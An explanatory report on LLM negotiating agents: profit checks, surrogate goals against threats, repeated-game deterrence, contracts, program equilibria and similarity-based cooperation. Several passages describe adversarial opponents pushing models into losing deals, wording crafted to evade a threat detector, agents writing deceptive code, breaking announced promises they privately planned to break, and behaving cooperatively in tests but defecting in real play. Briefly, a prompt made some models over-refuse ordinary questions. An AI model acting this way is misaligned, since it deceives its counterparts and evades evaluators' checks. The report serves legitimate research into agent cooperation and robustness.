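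A reasoning model can also put more effort into its own reasoning. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from low to high in their supply-contract game, negotiations shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. With the cost of delay subtracted, the share of the possible surplus that remained rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. Every negotiation ended in a deal at every setting, and the quality of the contracts, ignoring delay, did not detectably change.

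The theoretical benchmark is about 96%, so these agents still lost a lot to delay. A workflow that calculates the equilibrium opening offer might help. The seller in this game does not know whether the buyer expects to sell about 80 units or about 40. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer counters. Across the nine models, sellers instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint, which suits neither type of buyer. Liang and Xu did not test a workflow that calculates this offer.

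The closest comparison for the models of late 2026 may be Foster's experiment, in which a random-number tool helped Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna play less predictably. Current models can therefore still benefit from outside help with a specific operation, at least in small games. It remains unknown whether a full set of bargaining steps would help them.

### Guiding the model and checking its offers

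A developer can also leave the reasoning to the model and have code check the result. Even when prompted to consider something, the model may do so badly or ignore its own answer, but a rule in code blocks certain offers whatever reasoning produced them.

In Liang and Xu's game, the buyer orders q units for a total payment T. If D is the demand and each unit sells for 60, the buyer's expected profit is

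60 · E[min(D, q)] − T.

Suppose a buyer who expects demand of about 40 units accepts 60 units for 2,500. It can expect to sell about 40 for 2,400, so it loses about 100. The seller, whose costs are 30 per unit, makes 700. Code with access to the buyer's expected demand can calculate this expected loss before the acceptance becomes final.

The agents' instructions already told them to reject loss-making deals, but two ordinary models often accepted them. Loss-making contracts made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older reasoning model, and close to zero for the six newer ones. Most errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, but they did not test such checks.

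A check can be worthwhile for stronger models too, because they may meet a more skilful opponent. GPT-5.2 accepted no loss-making contracts when it played this game against itself, but the optimised opponents in *Profit is the Red Team* got it to accept deals that each lost it about 20 points. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also reports that frontier models accept prices worse than no deal and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists.

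Checks are easiest when the code can distinguish offers from ordinary talk. In Bergemann and colleagues' environment, agents can chat freely but must use a separate command to make a binding offer. A rule can then block any acceptance at a price above the buyer's limit while still letting the agents talk. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus that agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%.

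Blocking bad offers does not make a model find good ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports what happened when two Llama models played the game with two goods, with 30 trials per condition:

| Model | Conditions | Deals | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
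| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B did hardly better than an even split of both goods, which is 75% efficient. The checker made its results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance. Part of the rise in deals is an artefact of the scoring, because in two of the three conversations recorded as failures for Llama 3.1 8B, the agents had agreed on a division in words that the scoring program did not recognise.

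How well a check works also depends on where the developer sets the limit. In the freight tournament, the rules let carriers go up to 7.5% below a route's reference price. As a carrier, Llama 3.1 8B closed a deal every time, at an average of $113 below the reference price, and all of its accepted offers were legal.

A model that answers slowly or in the wrong format can lose deals under strict rules. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues allowed two retries after an invalid or late answer and ended the negotiation if both failed. A small DeepSeek-R1 model lost one deal by attaching a price to its acceptance three times in a row, which the format did not allow. The 70-billion-parameter version completed only 2.5% of its possible matches because its answers took about 92 seconds on the researchers' workstation, just over the 90-second limit. A workflow could avoid many of these losses by having code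 make a legal offer whenever the model fails to produce one.

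## When do separate prompts work better than one?

Separate prompts help when a model has to read something to prepare a decision but should ignore it when making that decision. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, studied an agent that should respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. A three-step workflow with separate contexts came much closer to this than a single prompt, and it had the fewest side effects. But they did not test the same three steps in one context, so some of the benefit may come from the steps rather than from separating them.

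### Deflecting a threat

In Oesterheld and colleagues' main example, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, so she tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business if he stays. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent to draw threats away from the things he cares about. For example, the agent might treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

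Alice loses nothing by switching threats. Let p be the probability that the agent gives in, G what Alice gains if it does, and c what it costs her to carry out the threat. If she always carries out a threat that the agent refuses, her average payoff is

pG − (1 − p)c.

Both threats cost her $100 and are equally likely to work, so this payoff is the same for both. If giving in would cost Bob L and the ads would cost him H, his average loss is pL + (1 − p)H when Alice threatens to run the ads, but only pL when she threatens to burn money.

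Suppose the agent gives in to a quarter of threats, and Alice gains $400 each time it does. Leaving the market costs Bob $500, and the ads would cost him $1,000. Alice averages $25 with either threat, but Bob's average loss falls from $875 with the ad threat to $125 with the other.

Bob could instead tell his agent never to give in, but that would make Alice worse off. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that threateners might punish such a policy by attacking what the target really cares about. An agent that gave in more readily to money-burning threats would attract more of them. The agent should therefore give in to the burning exactly as often as it gives in to the ads, for example a quarter of the time in both cases.

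According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term a year later. Baumann's example was an agent that cares about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres rarely occur naturally, so this goal would not affect the agent's other decisions. Money sometimes burns without anyone threatening to burn it, however, and Bob would not want his agent to spend his savings on fire prevention. The agent should care about burning money only when someone uses it as a threat, so it must be able to recognise threats.

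### Alice has to believe it

When the agent treats both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer one over the other, and a small doubt can make her go back to the ads. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is bluffing and that his agent would ignore a threat to burn money. Her chance of success with that threat drops from 25% to 22.5%, and her average payoff from $25 to $12.50, while the ads still earn her $25.

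Bob can compensate Alice for the risk. The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for the threatener. If Bob's agent treated the burning of $80 like $100 of ads, Alice would average $28 by threatening to burn money, despite her doubts.

Another way to persuade Alice is to make Bob's agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but tested equal treatment instead, partly because Bob would gain nothing from changing his agent this way if Alice ignored the surrogate goal. With equal treatment, Bob is no worse off if Alice doesn't believe him, as long as his agent still responds to ordinary threats as it did before.

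Baumann points out that an agent that really has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats against that goal. Announcing the goal is therefore easier before adopting it. A workflow may avoid this problem because it can change how an agent responds to certain threats without changing what the model wants. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, such a policy is enough, without a broad change in preferences. Bob could show Alice his code and prompts, but she would still need evidence that he was using them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards.

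### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how players bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for players who send representatives to play for them. The players can tell their representatives to value outcomes differently from how the players do, as Bob does with the burnt money.

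The game of Chicken shows why it matters that the improvement is "safe". Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace the original payoffs with better ones:

| Moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
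| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would earn each of them 3 on average. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects to earn 5 and will refuse. If both think this, they can't agree to the toss, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

The new payoffs avoid the disagreement. Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which preserves the drivers' preferences, including those between gambles. The drivers therefore have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and can expect each other to play the same way. Neither driver earns less in any row, so both should accept the new game whichever row they expect.

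To produce these payoffs, the drivers first commit to real actions that depend on which tokens they then choose, "dare" or "swerve". If both choose "dare", a random draw makes them actually crash with probability 5/12 and makes both swerve otherwise, which gives each an average of −2. For the other rows, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a third move that only the second driver has. It always leads to 8, 0, so the second driver would never choose it voluntarily, but the first can then pay the second a share of the 8. A payment of 3, for example, gives 5, 3.

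Bob's surrogate goal similarly keeps the bargaining the same while making failure less harmful. His agent only has to give in to the threat of burning as often as it would have given in to the threat of ads, so Alice and Bob do not have to agree on how often that is. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to get language models to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

### Detect, translate, respond

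The simplest method was a single prompt. It explained surrogate goals, told the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 just like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user, and listed examples of what does and doesn't count as such a threat. When faced with a threat to burn money, the model had to imagine the equivalent threat to harm the user, work out how it would have responded, and respond the same way.

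Examples of complete responses might have helped, but they are hard to write. If a model gives in to a certain threat 25% of the time, the examples have to show the right mixture of giving in and refusing, and that mixture is different for models with other habits.

The three-step workflow divides the task into separate calls. In one test scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. David knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumours about him. ScamCo then threatens to burn that amount of its own money unless he buys the listing.

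1. **Detect.** The model checks whether the text contains a coercive threat, whether the threat is literally to burn banknotes, and whether the money belongs to the threatener. All three must be true.
2. **Translate.** In a new context, the model rewrites the text so that ScamCo threatens to spend the same amount on something harmful, such as spreading the rumours. It has to leave everything else alone, including any sign that ScamCo might be bluffing.
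3. **Respond.** In another new context, the model receives the rewritten text with its usual instructions for handling threats, and decides whether David should give in.

If the model detects no money-burning threat, the code skips the translation and passes on the original text. The workflow therefore takes two calls for most inputs and three for a money-burning threat.

If the detection is correct and the translation is perfect, the final call receives the same text as if ScamCo had threatened to spread the rumours. The model must then give in with the same probability, although single answers can still vary. Bob does not need to know this probability or what causes it.

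In practice, both steps can go wrong. If the model detects the threat with probability d, its overall probability of giving in is

d · p<sub>T</sub> + (1 − d) · p<sub>B</sub>,

where p<sub>T</sub> is the probability of giving in to the translated threat and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability of giving in to a money-burning threat that reaches the final call unchanged. Suppose p<sub>T</sub> is 50% and p<sub>B</sub> is zero. A detector that misses one threat in ten lowers the overall probability to 45%. A translation that makes the rumours sound more damaging than they should would raise it.

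A single chain of thought can go through the same steps, but the original threat stays in the context. Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons why using a single chain might affect the decision. The model knows that burning the money won't hurt anyone it represents, so it may be less willing to give in, even after translating the threat correctly. The explanation of surrogate goals could also lead it to write like a game theory text and make the kind of decision typical of such texts.

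The separation works here because one rewritten paragraph contains everything the final call needs. But Hua and colleagues' bargaining agent uses the other side's messages to learn what that side wants, so starting a fresh context without them would remove useful information along with any manipulation.

### Measuring whether two responses match

Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 threat scenarios with GPT-4 and checked them by hand. Each scenario had three versions: one with an ordinary threat, one with a threat to burn money, and one with a pointless threat, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas. In every version, the model could only give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

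The test required changes to the models' usual instructions. Some models hardly ever gave in to any threat, so they would have treated ordinary and pointless threats alike without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The final instructions gave examples of when to give in and when to refuse, and told the models to ignore threats that would not harm the user.

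For each scenario, the researchers compared the rate of giving in to the money-burning threat under the new method with the original rate for the ordinary threat. They squared these differences and averaged them over the scenarios. An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

Random variation would make even a perfect method look bad on this measure. Suppose a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time. With 20 answers for each, the average squared difference between the observed rates is 0.25/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 points. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this error:

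(x̄ − ȳ)² − s<sub>x</sub>²/n − s<sub>y</sub>²/n.

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two observed rates, s<sub>x</sub>² and s<sub>y</sub>² are the sample variances of the answers (with giving in counted as 1 and refusing as 0), and n is 20. The result is correct on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is close to zero.

A separate set of 1,216 scenarios tested whether the surrogate goal changed how the models responded to burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 950 of them the money was at risk by accident, and in the other 266 someone planned to burn it, most often as performance art. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, such as a bush fire threatening a house full of cash. The aim was for the models to act as they would have without the surrogate goal, whether or not that meant saving the money.

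### The workflow against one prompt and fine-tuning

The third method was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In one version, Oesterheld and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching threats to burn money. They used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. This worked surprisingly well, even though the training responses included no mention of surrogate goals or explanation of why burnt money should matter. It also worked better than training GPT-3.5 on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model.

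These are the results for the main test and for the scenarios without threats:

| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, immediate answer | Much worse | Over 10 points |
| One prompt, chain of thought | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step workflow | Close second | Up to 1–5 points, depending on the model |

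(The changes are rough conversions from squared differences to percentage points. The fine-tuning figure is for models that also received the single prompt.)

Chain of thought reduced the single prompt's side effects, but the prompt still did much worse than the workflow in the main test. The workflow has an advantage in scenarios without threats because the surrogate goal can't affect the answer if the detection step correctly finds no threat. The final call then receives the original text and the usual instructions.

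Fine-tuning and the workflow also left the models' responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the single prompt changed them considerably. This matters for Bob's safety because Alice may not believe in the surrogate goal. The workflow did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats either, but the single prompt's effect varied by model.

The single prompt sometimes affected unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the workflow had little or no effect on the test scores.

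The workflow failed on one model, GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. Perhaps it refused because the translation step asks for a harmful threat. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so the small lead of fine-tuning over the workflow comes partly from comparing different models. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the translation step alone, and the workflow again did better than the single prompt.

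These results strongly favour the workflow over the particular prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote. They are weaker evidence that separating the contexts itself helps, because the workflow also told the model to detect, translate and respond, and the single prompt did not. Running those three steps in one context would show how much seeing the original threat influences the final decision.

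Newer models might also need less help. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and reasoning models may be better at following an instruction to treat one threat like another. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports, from informal experience, that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even with a lot of background material. The translation step doesn't require such reasoning, since the model only has to rewrite a paragraph.

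### Less convenient threats

Real targets of threats can do more than give in or refuse. Bob could answer negative ads with positive ones, but that response has no clear equivalent when the threat is to burn money. The workflow would need a fourth step to translate the response back, and sometimes there may be no sensible translation. A threat can also affect other people. Negative ads might draw in one of Bob's suppliers, while burning money would not.

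In the translation step, the model also has to guess what Alice would otherwise have threatened. The ScamCo scenario makes this easy by mentioning the rumours and their cost in advance. If Bob's agent knows only that a stranger is about to burn $100, it could imagine anything from a rude review to a broken window, and its chance of giving in would depend on which threat it imagined.

The harmless threat may also be more attractive than the harmful one, even when both cost the same. Spreading false rumours could get ScamCo sued, while burning its own banknotes probably carries less risk. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, lists private information as a major obstacle because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other side.

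Bob may still lose less overall even if he receives more threats. In the earlier example, an ordinary threat costs him $875 on average and a threat to burn money costs him $125, so he would have to receive more than seven times as many threats to lose more overall. But this margin shrinks quickly if his agent gives in more often. At a 75% chance of giving in, the average losses are $625 and $375, and fewer than twice as many threats would cancel the benefit.

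These experiments used fixed threats rather than live opponents, such as the profit-optimised ones that led directly prompted models into deals worse than no deal. An opponent that knew about the workflow could look for wording that the detector misses or that the translation step turns into an unusually frightening threat. A fresh context would not protect the final call from such a translation, because it receives only the rewritten text.

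## How can a cooperative agent protect itself?

A cooperative agent can protect itself by making its cooperation depend on what the opponent does, or by playing under rules that reward cooperation. With Sonnet, the threat of dropping the workflow for good should deter an opponent from dropping it first if there is at least a 47% chance of another negotiation. But the agent has to notice when the opponent drops the workflow, which is hard from the results alone. Contracts and mediators worked best in a 2026 comparison of several models. Promises, disclosed code and similarity scores can also support cooperation, but an opponent may be able to fake them.

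Adding rules learned from lost games to an agent's prompt helps it refuse bad deals, and surrogate goals make threats less harmful, but neither gives an opponent a reason to cooperate.

### Retaliating in later negotiations

If two Sonnet agents negotiated repeatedly and swapped roles at random, each would earn an average of 6.05 points if both used the workflow and 5.56 if neither did, based on Hua and colleagues' results. An agent that dropped the workflow while the other kept it would average 6.48.

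Each owner could use the workflow until the other side drops it, then switch to direct prompting forever. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger. Let δ be the probability that another negotiation follows the current one. An owner who always keeps the workflow expects 6.05/(1 − δ) points in total, while one who drops it gets 6.48 once and 5.56 every time after that. Keeping it is at least as good if

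6.05/(1 − δ) ≥ 6.48 + 5.56δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (6.48 − 6.05)/(6.48 − 5.56) = 0.43/0.92 ≈ 0.47.

This requirement is modest, since two agents with δ = 0.47 expect only about two negotiations in total. The threat is also credible, because once the opponent has dropped the workflow, retaliating earns 5.56 points, compared with 5.29 for carrying on as before.

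The calculation assumes that neither side knows which negotiation will be the last, and that a cheat can't come back under a new name. It also assumes that direct prompting is the opponent's best alternative. If a method designed to exploit the workflow earned 7.5 points instead of 6.48, the threshold would rise to 0.75. The threshold is also uncertain because the averages come from few negotiations. Raising the 6.48 by 0.2 points, roughly one standard error, moves the threshold to 0.56, and lowering it by the same amount moves the threshold to 0.32.

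### Noticing that the opponent has stopped cooperating

The most doubtful assumption is that each side can tell whether the other used the workflow. An agent sees its opponent's messages and offers but not the steps that produced them, and a directly prompted opponent can also send messages about fairness.

The agent could watch its own scores instead. It should average 6.05 points if the opponent uses the workflow and 5.29 if not. If the standard deviation of its scores is about 2 points, this gap reaches two standard errors after about 28 negotiations. An opponent that can cheat 28 times before the agent reacts will be deterred only if δ<sup>28</sup> ≥ 0.47, so δ must be at least 0.97.

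Faster detection brings false alarms. Suppose δ is 0.9 and two honest agents have a 5% chance of a false alarm after each negotiation. Under a grim trigger, there is a 31% chance that a false alarm ends their cooperation early. The average loss is small, about 1.5 points out of 60.5, because direct prompting is not much worse than the workflow for Sonnet. A more forgiving agent could retaliate for one negotiation and then return to the workflow. But an opponent who cheated would then gain 0.43 points now and risk losing only 0.49 later, so δ would have to be at least 0.88 to deter cheating.

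### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways of changing the rules of a game to support cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see what those partners did recently. In a more detailed version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
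- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose their move, and they know its rules in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's price. The models themselves proposed and voted on the terms for mediation and contracts.

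In theory, all four can make full cooperation an equilibrium, given enough future rounds and, for reputation, enough information. In practice, the results differed greatly. The table uses the same scale as before, from 0 if all defect to 1 if all cooperate:

| Rules | Average with all six models equally common | Average after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
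| Reputation, basic | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

"Adaptation" means 1,000 simulated steps in which models that earned more became more common. Without new rules, this removed what little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that cooperated badly. The simulation only changed how common the six models were, whereas the profit-optimised opponents searched for new strategies. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents with scaffolds or special training to future work.

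A mediator can protect an agent with almost no downside. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, whatever the other player does. For bargaining, a trusted platform could run the workflow for both sides, so neither could secretly drop it. But each side would still have to report its values to the platform, and Bob could gain by lying about his, as in the earlier example with the balls.

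A contract can remove the temptation to defect by making a defector pay the other player. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma must pay 3 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 5, and cooperation becomes the best move whatever the other player does. In Sonnet's adoption game, it would be enough to make a side that drops the workflow pay just over 0.43 points. If an inspection caught only a quarter of violations, the payment would have to exceed 1.72 points. Two honest sides would sometimes pay each other by mistake, but these payments would cancel out on average if mistakes affected both equally.

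A contract can help the group but benefit some members more than others. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

Honest players gained little from their reputation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. A player who could take on a new identity would therefore benefit from doing so even after cooperating.

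### Promises

An agent could also ask its opponent what it will do. Shi and colleagues ran experiments in which agents planned privately, announced a move and then acted. Their results suggest that the answer is of little use unless the agent knows the game and the opponent's model. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, but it broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for everyone. Agents that broke their word had often planned to, and in the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches matched the agent's private plan.

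The lone Llama agent that did so badly in the Diner's Dilemma seems to have treated announcements as commitments. Hearing more of them made its results worse. Alongside four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 points per round when it announced first and 0.23 when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap between its earnings and the others' lasted all ten rounds. Llama could have retaliated in later rounds, but it didn't do so effectively.

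An agent should check whether its partner's moves help it, as well as whether they match what the partner said. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents in this game, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although everyone still earned 2 points.

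An agent that ignores all messages loses a way to coordinate with an honest opponent. Messages greatly improved coordination in the Battle of the Sexes, but an agent should give them less weight in games where a player gains by misleading the other.

### Programs that read each other

A player's code can be better evidence of how it will act than a promise. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

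*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea of programs that read each other's code to work by McAfee in 1984. The simplest such program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit the program. But the program also defects against a cooperative opponent whose code differs only by a single space.

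Later designs respond to what the opponent's program does rather than how it is written. One cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this, so it can prove P.

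Another design cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. If both players use this design, each simulation may start another, but with ε at 5% the chain ends after 20 steps on average. An opponent that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, well below the 3 it would earn by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this chain to a repeated game and explains that the method has problems with more than two players because the simulations multiply. Oesterheld proves that, with suitable settings, the proof-based and simulation-based designs also cooperate with each other, so owners do not have to agree on one in advance.

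### Disclosing a workflow

The owner of a bargaining agent could disclose its code and prompts, including a rule to use the workflow only if the opponent's code has the same rule, and direct prompting otherwise. In Sonnet's adoption game, an opponent without the rule would then earn 5.56 points instead of 6.48, while one with the rule would earn 6.05. Both agents using the workflow would therefore be an equilibrium, even in a single negotiation.

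The agent has to understand the code it reads. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even after the researchers removed comments and class names. Models made more mistakes with programs that chose at random.

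The disclosed workflow would still work with an error rate of 12%. If both sides had the rule and each misread the other 12% of the time, each would earn about 6.01 points, so the protection would lower honest agents' scores by only 0.04 points. An opponent without the rule would earn 0.12 × 6.48 + 0.88 × 5.56 ≈ 5.67. But a disguise that fooled the reader about half the time would make cheating profitable, and the programs in this test were not written to deceive.

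Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, and told some to use deception where it helped. These agents sometimes wrote misleading code, but they exploited cooperative agents only moderately and did not earn much more than their opponents. Both sides could rewrite their programs after seeing the other's code and results, which gave victims a chance to respond that they would not have in a one-off negotiation.

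Prose can play the same role as code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine written strategies for deciding whether to share a sum with another player or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies in each pair and applied the decider's. The winning strategy shared only with those that would share with it, while always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions. However, a strategy that missed out on a share because it was misread lost about five times what it would have given up by sharing once. The test also left out the major risk that an agent writes one strategy and follows another, because the model that read the strategies also carried them out.

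### When the model inside is unpredictable

Disclosure helps only to the extent that it reveals what an agent will do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that if each player can make its program choose any move without changing what the opponent observes, the pure equilibria lead to the same outcomes as those of the original game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent has the same weakness if the agent can tell a test from the real game, because it can then cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

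A workflow's fixed code is easy to inspect, but the language model inside it may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trouble this can cause with an example in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, each side earns $20,000. If the robot defects, it takes her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to examine the robot before she decides.

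If Alice can learn the robot's exact move by examining it, she and Bob can do business. In one equilibrium, Alice examines the robot 80% of the time and otherwise trusts it without checking, while Bob sends a cheating robot 2% of the time. Alice earns $17,600 on average, so the need for protection costs her $2,400 compared with fully trusting an honest robot.

Now suppose Alice can learn only the probability p that the robot will cooperate. Trusting it earns her 20p − 100(1 − p) thousand dollars on average, which is positive if p is above 83.3%. Bob can therefore replace a fully honest robot with one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. She would still trust it after examining it, but would make only about $200 on average, less than the examination costs. She therefore has no reason to examine the robot, and without an examination Bob has no reason to be honest, so in equilibrium she refuses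 to lend.

Giving Alice a safer option can solve this problem. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, earning $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if p is at least 88%. Bob earns less from partial trust, so he has a reason to keep p that high. Full trust then earns Alice almost $6,000, enough to pay for the examination. In a negotiation, a small first deal might help in a similar way, as long as the opponent couldn't tell it was a trial.

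A disclosed workflow can therefore work like a program in a program equilibrium when code makes the important decision. If code checks for the shared rule and enforces a minimum share, the opponent can predict both steps, even if the model writes the messages. The opponent can at best estimate how often the rule will be honoured when the model makes that decision. As with surrogate goals, the opponent also needs evidence that the owner is running the disclosed workflow.

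### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents might cooperate without reading each other's code if they know they make decisions in similar ways. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0.

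Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, but if one switches to defecting, the other does the same with probability b. Switching then earns b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b points on average, which is less than the 2 points each earns when both cooperate if b is above one half. This argument is controversial because the agents choose separately, so one agent's switch does not cause the other's, and defecting still earns more whatever the other agent does.

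Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and never at 100%. A high score can therefore put a cooperative agent in danger even if nobody has faked it, because the opponent may respond to the same score by defecting.

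Faking a score also looks easy. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how an opponent will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated the score as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

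Real measurements can also lead honest agents to reject each other. When the similarity score was based on how often the models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, they averaged 1.02 points, hardly more than if they had all defected. When the models instead judged their similarity from each other's answers and explanations on the same test, the average rose to 1.62. But they cooperated more because they judged their similarity to be much higher than their actual rate of agreement.
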